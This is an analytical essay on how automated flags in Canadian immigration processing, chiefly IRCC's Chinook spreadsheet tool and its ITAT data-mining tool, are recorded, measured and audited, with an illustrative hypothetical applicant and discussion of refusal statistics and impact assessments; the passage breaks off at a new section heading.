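# Overseeing automated flags that are not centrally logged or published

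## What a flag is and which records it can leave

Public bodies that process visas, benefit claims or travellers' data receive more cases than their staff can examine closely, and many use software to mark some for extra attention. Such a mark, called a flag, may lead to an interview, a request for documents, a fraud investigation or nothing at all. Overseeing flags means finding out how often the software raises them, whose cases it flags, and how often the suspicion proves right. This is difficult when an agency does not count its flags or does not release the figures. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), for example, has no overall count of the keyword flags in its visa-processing tool Chinook. The statistics are "not tracked globally", according to *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), an IRCC briefing for a parliamentary committee.

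### How a flag arises

Every flag has an indicator, the criterion that triggers it. The simplest indicator is a keyword. An official adds a word to a list, perhaps the name of an employer or a travel agent, and the software checks the text of each new application against that list. A match can also help the applicant, and IRCC gives weddings and conferences as examples of keywords that mark an application for faster handling.

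Officials write rules by hand from experience, combining several facts, such as a first application, a recently opened bank account and a sponsor who has sponsored many others. Statistical scoring uses software to search past cases for characteristics associated with a particular outcome, score each new case, and flag those above a chosen threshold. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes how officers develop some of the department's rules from their expertise and machine learning finds others in large numbers of previously reviewed applications.

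These methods can also be combined. In *Mehrara*, a case about a refused study permit, Canada's Federal Court (2024) summarised evidence about a data-mining tool that compares incoming applications with patterns from older ones that had bad outcomes, such as a finding of misrepresentation. Those patterns can become risk indicators shown to visa officers, although the court also noted evidence of a firewall and an anti-bias process between the two. Staff in risk assessment units use the tool's results when deciding whether to make additional checks, according to IRCC's *Tools that protect the security of our immigration system*. The patterns reflect any imbalance in the old findings. If officers once investigated applicants from one country more than others, they will have found more misrepresentation there, and the software will learn to single out applications from that country.

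### From a flag to a decision

Suppose Nadia applies for a visitor visa to attend her sister's wedding and gives her employer as Meridian Textiles. Two months earlier, an officer found forged payslips from an unrelated firm, Meridian Trading, and added the word "Meridian" to the list of indicators. The software finds the word, and a second officer sees a mark beside Nadia's application when he opens it. He knows nothing about the payslips, but the mark makes him read her bank statements more warily. He finds her savings thin and refuses the visa because he is not satisfied that she will leave at the end of her stay.

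If Nadia has applied to Canada, IRCC's *Temporary residents* (2022) instructs the officer to record the circumstances of her application, the process he followed and his reasons for refusing it. She then receives a note with her refusal letter. IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* says that the department has sent these notes to most refused temporary-residence applicants since July 2025 and may remove portions of them. *Fair Process* (Tao, 2025), a law thesis on automated tools in Canadian immigration, reports that the notes omit the time stamp and other processing details found in the full file. Nadia's note mentions her savings, and it may well be an honest account of the officer's reasons, but it could still omit the word that first drew his attention.

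The flag and the refusal are thus separate events. In August 2024 an official told Canadian parliamentarians that a security risk indicator is "not a definitive statement that there is a risk" and that it prompts a question (openparliament.ca, 2024). According to IRCC's *Improvements in Security Screening Process* (2024), the border agency and the intelligence service introduced these indicators in 2018 to help officers choose which applications to refer for full screening.

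How separate the two events remain depends on what officials do with the flag. The EU's Court of Justice considered a private-sector version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only sent information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law if the recipient "draws strongly" on it, and it relied on the German court's finding that banks refused almost all applicants whose scores were too low. Otherwise, it reasoned, the duty to give the applicant an explanation would fall on the bank, which could not explain the score, rather than on the agency, which could. Applied to a government flag, this test depends on how often officials refuse the people whom the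 software flags, which Nadia's file alone cannot show.

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets rules for departments that automate administrative decisions. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it can apply when a system presents an officer with "an assessment, recommendation, score, summary or other information" during the decision. The guide includes simple rule-based systems as well as advanced AI, so the directive can cover even a crude keyword flag.

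### Four layers of record

A flag like Nadia's can leave traces in four places. The first is the list of indicators, together with its past versions. An auditor can use these to establish what the software was looking for on the day she applied, and whether that criterion was lawful and sensible. If someone has since deleted "Meridian", an auditor with only the current list can't explain her flag or carry out a replay, which means running an old set of indicators again over archived cases to see which ones it would have flagged.

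The case record is whatever Nadia's own file contains about the flag. It should show whether the software flagged her, on which indicator, and what the officer did about it. Without such an entry, she cannot contest the flag, and a judge cannot know there was one. An explicit "no flag" is useful too, because a blank field could mean that nobody filled it in.

A central log gathers every flag into one searchable record, with the date, the indicator and the outcome of the case. A bad indicator becomes visible only at this level. If "Meridian" has matched 400 applications and led to the discovery of one forged payslip, a search of the log will show this within minutes. Without the log, the 400 applications look unrelated, and the officer who added the word never learns how it performed.

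The last layer is published statistics. With these, legislators, journalists and applicants can check for themselves, rather than rely on the agency's assurance, whether it flags one nationality more than another and whether flagging turns up enough to justify the intrusion. A single national total would not reveal differences between groups, and statistics on refusals cannot replace statistics on flags.

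### Four ways a record can be missing

An agency that reports having no figures may be in any of four situations, and an overseer's options differ greatly among them.

A flag may never have been recorded, because it appeared on an officer's screen and the software did not save it. It cannot be recovered, although rerunning the old indicators on the old applications may give an estimate if both survive. The agency may instead have recorded its flags only in individual files. Counting them is then slow but possible, because someone can open a sample of files and tally the entries. Flags may also be logged but secret, in which case the agency could produce the figures immediately and the obstacle is a legal or policy choice about who may see them. Finally, the record may have been deleted, which raises the questions of who ordered the deletion, when, and whether a copy remains in another system.

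Official language often fails to distinguish these situations. In an answer in Canada's Parliament, reproduced on openparliament.ca, the government described keyword statistics as "not tracked and are therefore unavailable", but said any flags would be in the notes on individual applications. That nobody had counted the flags does not mean they cannot be counted. One tool can also have several kinds of gap. IRCC withholds the keywords themselves, and the Federal Court criticised the department's daily deletion of the material its processing technology generates.

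### Flag rate, hit rate and group ratio

Three figures describe how flags work across many cases. The flag rate is the number of flagged cases in a group divided by all cases in that group. The hit rate is the number of flagged cases in which the suspected problem is confirmed, divided by all flagged cases. The group ratio is one group's flag rate divided by another's. With invented numbers:

| | Group A | Group B |
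|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 100 | 200 |
| Problem confirmed | 30 | 40 |
| Flag rate | 10% | 20% |
| Hit rate | 30% | 20% |

The group ratio is 20% divided by 10%, or 2, so the software flags members of group B twice as often. Flags on group B are also right less often. The software may flag members of group B on less evidence, but the table does not prove it.

Suppose that everyone flagged in group A has a 30% chance of having the problem and everyone flagged in group B has a 20% chance. A single threshold of 15% would produce these figures. So would thresholds of 25% for group A and 15% for group B, but the software would then pass over people in group A with a 20% risk while flagging people in group B with the same risk. The counts would be the same in both cases, though a group ratio of 2 is still a good reason to start examining individual files. *The Problem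 of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) describes this problem for searches and concludes that comparisons of search rates and hit rates are "at best partial indicators of discrimination". It proposes estimating the thresholds directly, which requires more data than the totals.

Another limit of the hit rate is that it covers only the cases that somebody checked. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses the observed data as the product *ZY\**, where *Y\** is the true outcome and *Z* is 1 if anyone observed it and 0 if not. If the agency in the example investigates every flagged case and no others, the true number of problem cases could be anything from 30 to 930 in group A and from 40 to 840 in group B, so the figures do not show which group has more. A random check of unflagged cases would narrow these ranges.

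The problem is worse for visas, because nobody can observe whether an applicant who was refused entry would have overstayed. If the agency counts refusals as hits, it would record Nadia's case as a success for "Meridian", even if the flag helped cause the refusal by making the officer more suspicious.

### Why refusal rates and signatures are weak evidence

A low refusal rate doesn't rule out harm, because flags can harm people well before any decision. If officers refuse only the 70 people in the table whose problem they confirmed, the refusal rate is 3.5%. But another 230 people, 70 in group A and 160 in group B, were wrongly flagged and may have waited longer or answered more questions than other applicants.

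A human signature also does not show that someone tested the flag. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, illustrates how oversight can be a formality for ordinary reasons. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax data against the income welfare recipients had reported, many employees, working under targets that rewarded volume, passed on debt notices without proper review.

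In a study of 1,411 people in Italy and Germany, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gave AI recommendations to hiring and banking professionals and found them equally likely to follow a fair system and a discriminatory one. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that the fair system reduced gender bias, but the professionals' own prejudices still influenced the outcome. Assurances that a caseworker has the final say therefore deserve some caution. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes one such assurance, in a public register's entry on the decision-support tool Avola, as "comforting but shaky".

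Human review can improve on a risk score. In a child-protection field experiment, *Better Together?* (2025) found that staff working with a risk algorithm produced smaller disparities in who was investigated than staff working alone. They also did better than a simulated rule that selected the children with the highest predicted risk. But the researchers knew this because they could compare outcomes with and without the algorithm, and an agency that keeps no usable record of its flags cannot make that comparison for its own staff.

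### Routes to oversight

In an internal review, the agency checks its own tool, can see every record that exists, and chooses which questions to ask. In an independent audit, a body that the agency does not control examines those records. A person or a newspaper can also demand records by law through an access request, subject to exemptions, and can go to court if refused. However, *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) explains that Canadian judges concentrate more on the officer's reasons than on the tool. Boards with privileged access may inspect secret indicators and logs on the public's behalf without publishing them.

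## Canada's Chinook: how visa flags are entered, shown and recorded

Chinook is a spreadsheet tool that IRCC officers use to process applications for visitor visas, study permits and work permits. The department keeps its official record of every case in a separate program, the Global Case Management System (GCMS), which spreads each application over several screens. Each screen could take a long time to load in visa offices abroad with slow connections. The workload was also growing fast, with overseas study permit applications rising by 222% between 2011 and 2019. A team of visa officers and in-house technical staff responded by writing the first version of Chinook in Microsoft Excel, at first without oversight from legal experts, according to court documents cited in *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* (Balakrishnan, 2021).

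Officers began using Chinook in March 2018. IRCC's *CIMM — Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022) describes that year as a pilot and gives 2019 as the official launch. Few people outside the department knew of Chinook until 2021, when Andie Daponte, an IRCC director who had helped to build it, described it in affidavits for two court cases. The affidavits date from about April and July of that year, according to the access request behind IJF's *A-2021-70080* (2022). Officials had sent the immigration minister no briefing note on Chinook since 2015, according to IRCC's *Inquiry of Ministry* (2022), a written reply to a member of Parliament.

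### Many applications on one sheet

Chinook has modules for managing files, managing indicators, and handling the steps before and after a decision. It copies details such as age, citizenship, marital status and purpose of visit from GCMS into columns on a sheet that shows many applications together. Officers receive their assigned applications through the tool and can complete some administrative steps in batches. A program assistant may already have added short summaries of each applicant's finances and travel history.

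The officer reads the applications in Module 3 and makes the decision in Module 4, as the Federal Court explained in *Mehrara*. To refuse an application, the officer picks from a multiple-choice list of grounds, and the software suggests wording that the officer can change or ignore. *Chinook*, a summary of the court evidence by the immigration lawyer Meurrens, describes a notice that appears when an officer opens the software. The notice warns that the sheet does not replace reading the documents and asks officers to write their own note if the suggested one does not match their reasons.

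The software does not check whether officers follow this advice. Daponte testified that the deciding officer must review everything and agree with the assistant's notes. But according to Balakrishnan, Chinook does not track whether the officer went back to the full file in GCMS, and it has no oversight function that requires managers to review an officer's use of the tool afterwards.

It is also unclear whether officers using Chinook save time only because data loads faster or also because they read less of each application. IRCC's *CIMM* (2022), a briefing for the House of Commons immigration committee, reports that a sample study from December 2020 found an efficiency gain of 18-30%. IRCC credited shorter delays in loading data, which it said allowed a shorter review time per application. The percentage does not separate time saved on loading from time saved on reading, and if officers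 read less, some applicants may have lost a fair hearing.

### How an indicator reaches the officer

The indicator module holds what IRCC calls risk indicators and local word flags. Officers use them to find applications in the queue that may raise concerns or deserve priority. Each entry begins when an officer notices something, such as the forged payslips from Meridian Trading in Nadia's case.

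IRCC has been less clear about who enters and approves the indicators. In 2022 it wrote that officers identify indicators and submit them "for entry into Chinook", which suggests that someone else at least types them in. In 2024 IRCC repeated this but added that officers in the field put information into the module themselves. The Federal Court referred to "approved" risk indicators without saying who approves them or what test they apply. If an officer can add an indicator without review, that officer could flag every client of a travel agent because of one bad case.

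Once an indicator is in place, any match appears on the sheet with the applicant's details. The officer may not know the reason for it, as in Nadia's case. In *Mehrara*, the officer who had refused the study permit said under cross-examination that she did not know what the risk indicators in Chinook were. No indicator had matched that application, so the court found that the indicators had played no part in her decision. If one had matched, she would have had little basis for judging how much weight to give it.

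Indicators may also stay on the list after the risk has passed. In its 2022 and 2024 briefings to the committee, IRCC mentioned neither an expiry date for indicators nor a schedule for reviewing them. If the owner of Meridian Trading went to prison and the forgeries stopped, the entry "Meridian" would keep flagging employees of Meridian Textiles until someone removed it. Even a conscientious reviewer would have trouble spotting this without a central log.

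### What remains in the file

After finishing an application, officers copy their reasons and any indicator or flag word from the sheet into GCMS. If the application had no match, the relevant GCMS field reads "N/A". The file in *Mehrara* had this entry and a line stating that "Chinook 3+" had assisted in the processing. With both entries, a reader can tell an unflagged application from one that never went through Chinook.

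IRCC instructed officers not to save these sheets and to delete them every day. According to Balakrishnan, Daponte said that the sheets posed a privacy risk and that staff would have to black out much of each one before showing it to anyone outside the department. In its 2022 briefing, IRCC also said that Chinook stores no client information, to avoid creating a new database of personal data.

The privacy concern is a reasonable ground for deleting the sheets, since each lists many people and one stray copy could expose all of them. It is a weaker reason for not counting flags. Officers could delete the sheets and still keep a monthly tally, without names, of how often each indicator matched and how many of those applications they refused.

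Daily deletion also makes the GCMS entry hard to verify. Officers copy and paste the flag into GCMS, and if one forgets or pastes the wrong text, the sheet that would show the mistake is gone by the next day. An auditor could find the error only through a replay.

The column of the sheet that contains officers' working notes is never transferred to GCMS. A Chinook manual compares these notes to a "post-it note", and the Federal Court regarded them as passing thoughts that the final reasons replace. But they are also a natural place for an officer to write that a flag looked serious or was obviously a coincidence. Will Tao, the immigration lawyer who later wrote *Fair Process*, told Balakrishnan that the notes he obtained through access requests had once run to several pages and had become scarcer.

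More is missing from the totals than the phrase "not tracked globally" might suggest. In March 2022 the government told the House of Commons that it had no refusal rates by keyword either, according to openparliament.ca. Two months earlier, IRCC could not say how many applications officers had processed with Chinook, because its use was optional. If the "Chinook 3+" line is standard in more recent files, a text search of GCMS could now supply that number. The word "globally" leaves open whether some visa offices keep their own counts.

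### The tool that mines past applications

The data-mining system described in *Mehrara* is the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool (ITAT). It compares new applications with older ones that had bad outcomes, using machine learning to find patterns. IRCC piloted it in 2020 and 2021 and launched it in 2023.

Descriptions of the tool differ on what counts as a bad outcome. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a note that prepares the minister for questions in Parliament, describes the tool as looking for cases in which officers confirmed an attempt to misuse the system, such as a fraudulent document. Tao's evidence in *Mehrara* gave a longer list of adverse characteristics, including criminality, misrepresentation and "potential refugee claimant". Claiming asylum is lawful, so a pattern that predicts asylum claims is not evidence of fraud.

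When a new application fits a pattern, a risk assessment unit may check it, for example by asking a bank whether it issued a statement. The officer who decides the application receives only the result of the check. According to IRCC, only the risk assessment units know that the tool is scanning a particular type of application, and the same check could have happened without the tool. The department says this arrangement guards against officers refusing people just because software flagged them.

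This separation is a sensible precaution, because Nadia's officer could not have reacted to a pattern he never saw. But it also makes the flag harder to trace. Her file might show that someone had verified her statements without showing that ITAT had prompted the check, and an "N/A" in the field for Chinook's indicators would not rule out ITAT's involvement. An auditor counting these flags would need the risk assessment units' records as well as the notes in GCMS.

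ITAT's patterns can also reach the deciding officer indirectly, as risk indicators in Chinook. IRCC has told Parliament that its analytics systems operate independently of Chinook, which could still be true if a person transfers the pattern and the two programs exchange no data. The Federal Court did not explain how the firewall and the anti-bias process between them work. To the deciding officer, an indicator that arrived this way would look much like one that a colleague had written from experience.

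Statistics Canada independently reviewed ITAT's design, and IRCC assessed the tool for possible discrimination. IRCC also completed an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that federal bodies use to rate the risk of an automated system. These checks covered how IRCC built the tool and what it expected the tool to do. IRCC states that ITAT has improved verification work but gives no hit rate.

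### The dispute over presentation

IRCC has defended Chinook in much the same terms since 2022. It says the tool contains no artificial intelligence or built-in decision-making algorithm and does not recommend decisions. It also says that officers write the indicators, may choose not to use the tool, and remain responsible for each decision and the reasons for it. According to the department, Chinook sorts files by their status in GCMS, not by keyword. Some flags favour the applicant, and an official told members of Parliament in February 2022 that the department points out such facts to officers whether they work in Chinook, in GCMS or on paper (openparliament.ca). The department maintains that Chinook displays the same information more quickly and that applicants benefit because they wait less.

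Most of this is consistent with the evidence that has emerged in court. But the claim that Chinook displays only what is already in GCMS needs qualifying. Nadia's application contains the name Meridian Textiles, but the suspicion about the word "Meridian" came from somebody else's payslips. A risk indicator therefore adds information to the application, and it enters GCMS because an officer copies it there. Keywords can also affect the order of work, despite the rule about sorting, because some of them mark applications for faster handling.

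Lawyers who criticise Chinook mostly accept that officers make the decisions, but they object that the layout affects what officers notice. Tao told Balakrishnan that showing nationality and age apart from the applicant's full story makes possible triggers of discrimination more prominent. He added that visa offices around the world already decide inconsistently and can now choose their own risk indicators. Another lawyer, whose testimony to members of Parliament appears on openparliament.ca, suspected that officers were processing applications in bulk without reading them in full.

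The refusal of Abigail Ocran, a student from Ghana, became the best-known example. Her refusal letter described her uncle in Canada, who was paying for her studies, as too distant a connection, but also stated that her family ties to Canada made her unlikely to leave. Her lawyer argued that an officer who had read the file thoroughly would have noticed the contradiction. That may be true, but officers can also write contradictory reasons without using Chinook. Ocran lost her case in 2022. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, who later represented the applicants in *Mehrara*, thought a faster tool might have benefits, including lower costs and clearer standards, but she said many of her clients would rather pay higher fees for a thorough review.

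Neither side has produced evidence that would settle whether Chinook and its flags affect officers' decisions. The results IRCC has reported from its 2020 study concern speed. IRCC could give the same applications to two groups of officers, one using Chinook and the other using GCMS alone, and compare their decisions. It could also add or remove a flag at random to measure how much the flag itself changes the refusal rate.

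### Refusal rates before and after Chinook

Without such a test, critics have pointed to a rise in study permit refusal rates after Chinook was introduced. Balakrishnan reported the overall rates below from documents in the *Ocran* case. The figures for Algeria and Bangladesh, by applicants' country of residence, are calculated from counts that IRCC gave Parliament.

| Year | Refusal rate, all countries | Refusal rate, Algeria | Decisions, Algeria | Refusal rate, Bangladesh |
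|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 31% | 79% | 1,972 | 45% |
| 2017 | 33% | 77% | 2,790 | 42% |
| 2018 | 34% | 79% | 5,347 | 47% |
| 2019 | 40% | 78% | 10,768 | 58% |
| 2020 | 53% | 86% | 9,441 | 63% |

For India, one of the largest sources of students, the rate rose from 34% in 2018 to 57% in 2020, according to CILA, an association of Canadian immigration lawyers. In cross-examination, Ocran's lawyer asked Daponte whether Chinook had caused the overall increase. Daponte did not answer, on the advice of government counsel.

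The timing fits that suspicion, but it also fits other explanations. The pandemic disrupted 2020, the year of the largest jump. The mix of applicants was also changing. Between 2018 and 2019, the number of decisions on applicants living in Algeria doubled, while their refusal rate stayed just under 80%. Growth in a group with such a high refusal rate pushes up the overall rate even if officers treat every application as they did before.

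A changing mix of countries cannot explain the rise of 11 percentage points in Bangladesh's rate in the same year. Officers may have become stricter with these applicants, whether or not Chinook contributed, or the applications may have been weaker. Algeria's flat rate does not rule out an effect from Chinook, because officers handling those files may have used it less or used different indicators.

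The member of Parliament who put the written question to IRCC asked for a comparison between applications that officers processed with Chinook and those they processed without it, but the department could not supply one. Such a comparison would need careful interpretation, because offices with slow connections had the most reason to adopt Chinook, and their applicants may differ from those elsewhere in ways that affect refusals. Any effect it showed would also be that of the whole tool. Isolating the effect of flags would require knowing which applications had one.

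### The move to the cloud

IRCC has been planning to replace the Excel version for years. By October 2021 some offices were already using a web or cloud version, and the department had agreed a contract of about C$1.8 million with the consultancy Accenture to develop a replacement. In May 2022 IRCC expected to finish the move by the end of the 2022-23 fiscal year. In a February 2024 briefing, IRCC still described Chinook as an Excel tool whose cloud version was in early development, and it gave 2023, which had already ended, as the expected completion date. It also listed two reviews of Chinook recommended by a parliamentary committee as still to come, although they had been due in autumn 2023.

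BCF (2024), a Canadian law firm, wrote in November 2024 that Chinook was "being deployed on a Cloud platform". In February 2026, IRCC was still using Chinook and described it in a note as a processing aid without AI. The note does not mention the cloud move, the daily deletion of records or any count of flags.

The move could make oversight much easier. It is hard to build a central log from separate spreadsheets that officers delete each evening, but a shared online system can automatically record every match, with the date and the indicator. IRCC would still have to decide to keep that record.

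## Canada's choice between internal review and an outside audit

In May 2022 the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration reported on the refusal of study permits, especially to students from French-speaking Africa. Its *CIMM Committee Report* contains 35 recommendations, ten of which concern Chinook, similar software or checks on officers' decisions. The committee cannot order a department to carry them out. In its *Government Response to the Eighth Report of the House of Commons*, the government agreed "either partially or in full" with every recommendation, but on most of the points that matter for flags it offered less than the committee had requested.

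### What each request could reveal

| Committee's request | What it could reveal about flags | Government's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit of Chinook, with a published report | Flag rates and hit rates, if the auditor sees the indicators and the case records | Only if an impact assessment requires a third-party review |
| Algorithmic impact assessment | The purpose of the indicators and the safeguards around them, but no counts | Yes |
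| Independent race-equity review | Whether some groups attract more flags | An analysis by IRCC that would cover race |
| Independent oversight of Chinook and AI tools | Changes in the indicators over time | IRCC to explore an external ethics body |
| Regular blind reviews of sampled applications | Whether a second officer reaches the same decision | Periodic "integrity assurance exercises" inside IRCC |
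| Automatic third-party audits of offices with high refusal rates | How those offices use indicators | Agreement in principle, but no plan for the audits |
| Ombudsperson with enforcement powers | Patterns in complaints | A study of feasibility |

In its ten recommendations, the committee did not ask IRCC to count its flags. The third-party audit would come closest. An auditor with access to GCMS could sample files from one visa office, read the indicator field in each, and compare how often officers refused flagged and unflagged applicants. The auditor could also ask who approves indicators and who removes old ones. But the committee did not specify what the audit should examine, and an auditor hired only to test the software's reliability could approve Chinook without examining indicators such as "Meridian".

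The government listed the characteristics that IRCC already holds for foreign students, including age, gender, education, country of birth and citizenship. Race was not on the list, and the committee wanted IRCC to start collecting it. A race-equity review could therefore compare flag rates by nationality immediately, but not by race until IRCC had collected that data.

Automatic audits based on refusal rates would miss an office whose flags mostly cause delays. An ombudsperson who relies on complaints would not hear from people like Nadia, who have no reason to complain about a keyword they don't know about.

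### The government's conditions

The government made any outside review of Chinook depend on the impact assessment. IRCC would complete and publish the assessment as part of the move to the cloud, and would comply if the result required a third-party peer review. Since departments fill in the assessment questionnaire themselves, IRCC's answers would determine whether an outsider had to examine the tool.

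The race-equity review became part of a Gender-Based Analysis Plus, the federal government's method for assessing how a policy affects different groups of people. The government reasoned that such a comprehensive analysis would "inherently include" race equity. But the committee had asked for an independent review, and IRCC would conduct this one itself.

Instead of blind reviews, the government described work already under way to find institutional bias in GCMS data. IRCC would regularly examine case files, including applicants' supporting documents, and consider outside factors that might explain why some groups fare worse. These reviews could well expose a bad indicator, because a reviewer who sees both the flag and the applicant's payslips can check whether the suspicion was right. However, the government did not promise to hide the first officer's decision from the reviewer, to publish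 the results or to check the indicators at all.

On independent oversight, the government warned that additional requirements would affect IRCC's ability to be "agile and responsive". This would be a serious objection if an outside body had to approve every new keyword, since forgers can switch to a different employer's name before the body meets. It is a much weaker objection to an annual audit of keywords that officers have already used.

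### How a score triggers a peer review

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes a senior official in each federal department responsible for the systems in their programme. The official must complete an algorithmic impact assessment and release the results before a system goes into production, then update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Tao notes exceptions for internal tools that do not deal with clients and for projects begun before April 2019. He adds that several scholars consider the directive largely unenforceable.

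The questionnaire contains 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The score places the system at one of four levels, from level 1 for reversible and temporary effects to level 4 for irreversible and permanent ones. IRCC (2023) gave one of its other tools 52 points for risk and 35 for mitigation. The mitigation points did not lower the risk score, and the tool was rated level 2.

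Peer review is compulsory from level 2. The department must consult at least one qualified expert and publish the full review or a plain-language summary. The expert can come from a university or a non-governmental organisation, but also from a vendor or another government institution. Under guidance from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025), the reviewer checks the impact assessment and its supporting documents for accuracy, technical soundness and ethical problems.

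Whether Chinook needs an outside review depends on whether IRCC scores it at level 1 or level 2. In December 2023 IRCC gave Parliament a table of seven systems with published assessments. All were at level 2, including three that did not use AI, so not using AI would not by itself keep Chinook at level 1. But those systems sort applications, approve some of them or pick out cases for checks, and IRCC maintains that Chinook does none of these things. According to Tao, no department had rated a system above level 2 on the four-level scale by 2025, even when the system used facial recognition to help remove people from Canada.

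The level also sets duties on notice, human involvement, explanation, training, planning and approval. At levels 3 and 4, departments must document in more detail how a system works and how it supports decisions. None of these duties requires a department to count how often a system flags a case, so a department could meet them all without keeping a central log.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which administers the directive, has revised it repeatedly. It announced changes from a third review in its *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. For the fourth review, the secretariat consulted until January 2025 and planned to publish the result late that spring, according to its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*.

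### Whether a keyword list falls under the directive

Under IRCC's own test, set out in *Uses of technology across the department*, a tool needs no assessment if it neither makes nor recommends an administrative decision about a client. The page lists a processing aid, evidently Chinook, that gathers application information into one spreadsheet, and describes it as "No rules used".

This description is hard to reconcile with the indicator module. The instruction "If the application contains 'Meridian', show a mark" is a rule, even if an officer wrote it and the software only searches for a word. IRCC told the committee in 2024 that indicators can highlight "a particular factor of concern".

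The directive seems to cover such a rule, though this is less clear. IRCC can argue that highlighting a word is not a recommendation, because the officer is free to ignore it. But Tao describes the directive as covering "related assessments" about a client as well as decisions, and according to the federal guide, its scope includes simple rules. A colleague's suspicion, passed on through a risk indicator, looks like an assessment of Nadia even if nobody has recommended a refusal.

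IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* already places two modules of another simple tool, the Administrative Activities Support Tool, within the directive's scope. The tool helps staff with clerical tasks such as creating bulk emails and matching medical examinations to applications, and the department describes it as recommending which records belong together. The same approach could bring Chinook's indicator module under the directive while leaving its file-management module out. The case for including indicators is at least as strong, since an unfair risk indicator might contribute to a refusal, while a mistaken medical match might delay an application.

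IRCC could also argue that Chinook's age exempts it from assessment. Officers began using it in 2018, and the department exempts its electronic travel authorization system because it developed that system before the requirement existed. The argument is weaker for a cloud version of Chinook built years later. IRCC agreed in 2022 to assess Chinook anyway, which is consistent with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's (2024) advice that departments consider voluntarily following the directive for AI systems outside its scope.

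### An assessment still in progress

IRCC has yet to publish an impact score for Chinook, its spreadsheet tool. In October 2023 IRCC told the committee to expect the assessment that autumn, but it was still outstanding at a February 2024 briefing. The table of published assessments that Parliament received between the two briefings did not include Chinook. In June 2026 the department's technology page still marked the assessment "In progress". The government made its promise of a third-party review conditional on the score, so the review has been neither triggered nor ruled out.

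The delay may be related to the cloud move, which has also fallen behind schedule. But officers were meanwhile using the Excel version to decide real applications, and IRCC could have assessed that version first. It did assess the clerical support tool, and published that assessment in March 2025, according to the Open Government Portal.

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, released its first AI strategy in February 2026. *Canada's immigration department has published its first-ever AI strategy* (Moosapeta and Shank, 2026) lists the strategy's principles, which include accountability, transparency and fairness, and reports that it provides a framework for categorising uses of AI. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* presents this framework as a formal system of governance. The main overseer is a committee of the department's senior executives, according to IRCC's *Question Period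 Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister from the same month.

An AI strategy may do little to govern Chinook, which the department insists is not AI. The immigration law firm Bellissimo Law Group (2026) argued that governance should extend beyond AI because Chinook shapes how officers review applications, even if it makes no predictions. The firm also complained that independent audits of immigration tools remain limited and are not consistently public.

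### What reviewers of other tools examined

IRCC has completed an algorithmic impact assessment for ITAT, its data-mining tool, but not yet for Chinook. The department rated ITAT at level 2 and published the assessment in December 2022. The public record for IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) lists "comprehensive risk profiles" and more efficient verification as expected benefits.

Reevely (2023), in *Feds use artificial intelligence to hunt for fraud in immigration applications*, reported that IRCC had sought outside advice on the algorithm only from Statistics Canada, which reviewed the tool's design. The assessment mentioned procedures for testing the data for bias and handling outdated data, but IRCC had published neither. When Reevely asked what they were, a spokesperson replied in general terms, and she did not answer his question about how many files the tool had flagged.

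Ana Brandusescu, who studies AI policy at McGill University, told Reevely it was a "weird categorization" to count a reviewer from elsewhere in the federal government as external. Statistics Canada's review was worth having because the agency knows a great deal about data and does not decide visa applications. But the agency is part of the government whose tool it reviewed, so applicants who distrust that government may not find its approval reassuring.

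Brandusescu's colleague Renée Sieber was more concerned about bias in the past decisions the tool learns from. Removing details such as age and location might help, but it could also discard information that some decisions need. A design review can show whether IRCC considered this problem, but finding out whether its solution worked requires examining which applicants the tool flagged after launch and what the checks found.

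Introducing ITAT may also have made that examination harder. The department says staff previously chose applications for spot checks at random or from their impressions of fraud trends. If the tool's suggestions have replaced the random checks, IRCC no longer has the comparison it needs to tell whether ITAT finds more fraud than random selection would.

IRCC's *Peer review of the International Experience Canada work permit eligibility model* shows how such a review works. The model identifies routine work permit applications and approves their eligibility automatically. Data scientists at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, reviewed it from documents that IRCC supplied: descriptions of the design, the impact assessment, the Gender-Based Analysis Plus and a proposed plan for monitoring the model after launch. A reviewer can spot a missing safeguard or a poorly planned test in such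 documents, but cannot tell from them how the model will perform on later applicants, and may not know about a document that IRCC did not send.

Reviewers sometimes report such limits themselves. According to Tao, a government department that reviewed ReportIn, a border agency app using Amazon's facial recognition, noted that the technology was difficult to test because it was opaque. The public seldom sees such remarks, because very few of the 26 impact assessments Tao had counted across the federal government by June 2025, 11 of them from IRCC, were published with their peer reviews. The year before, he had posted three of IRCC's missing reviews on his blog. IRCC has since pointed to the work permit model, for which it published the assessment, the peer review and the equity analysis, and said it would continue to post such material for other tools.

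A peer review of Chinook along these lines would be useful, especially if it established who approves indicators and how long they stay on the list. It would probably not show how often an indicator such as "Meridian" had been right. To find that out, the reviewer would need the case records as well as a description of the software.

### Access against independence

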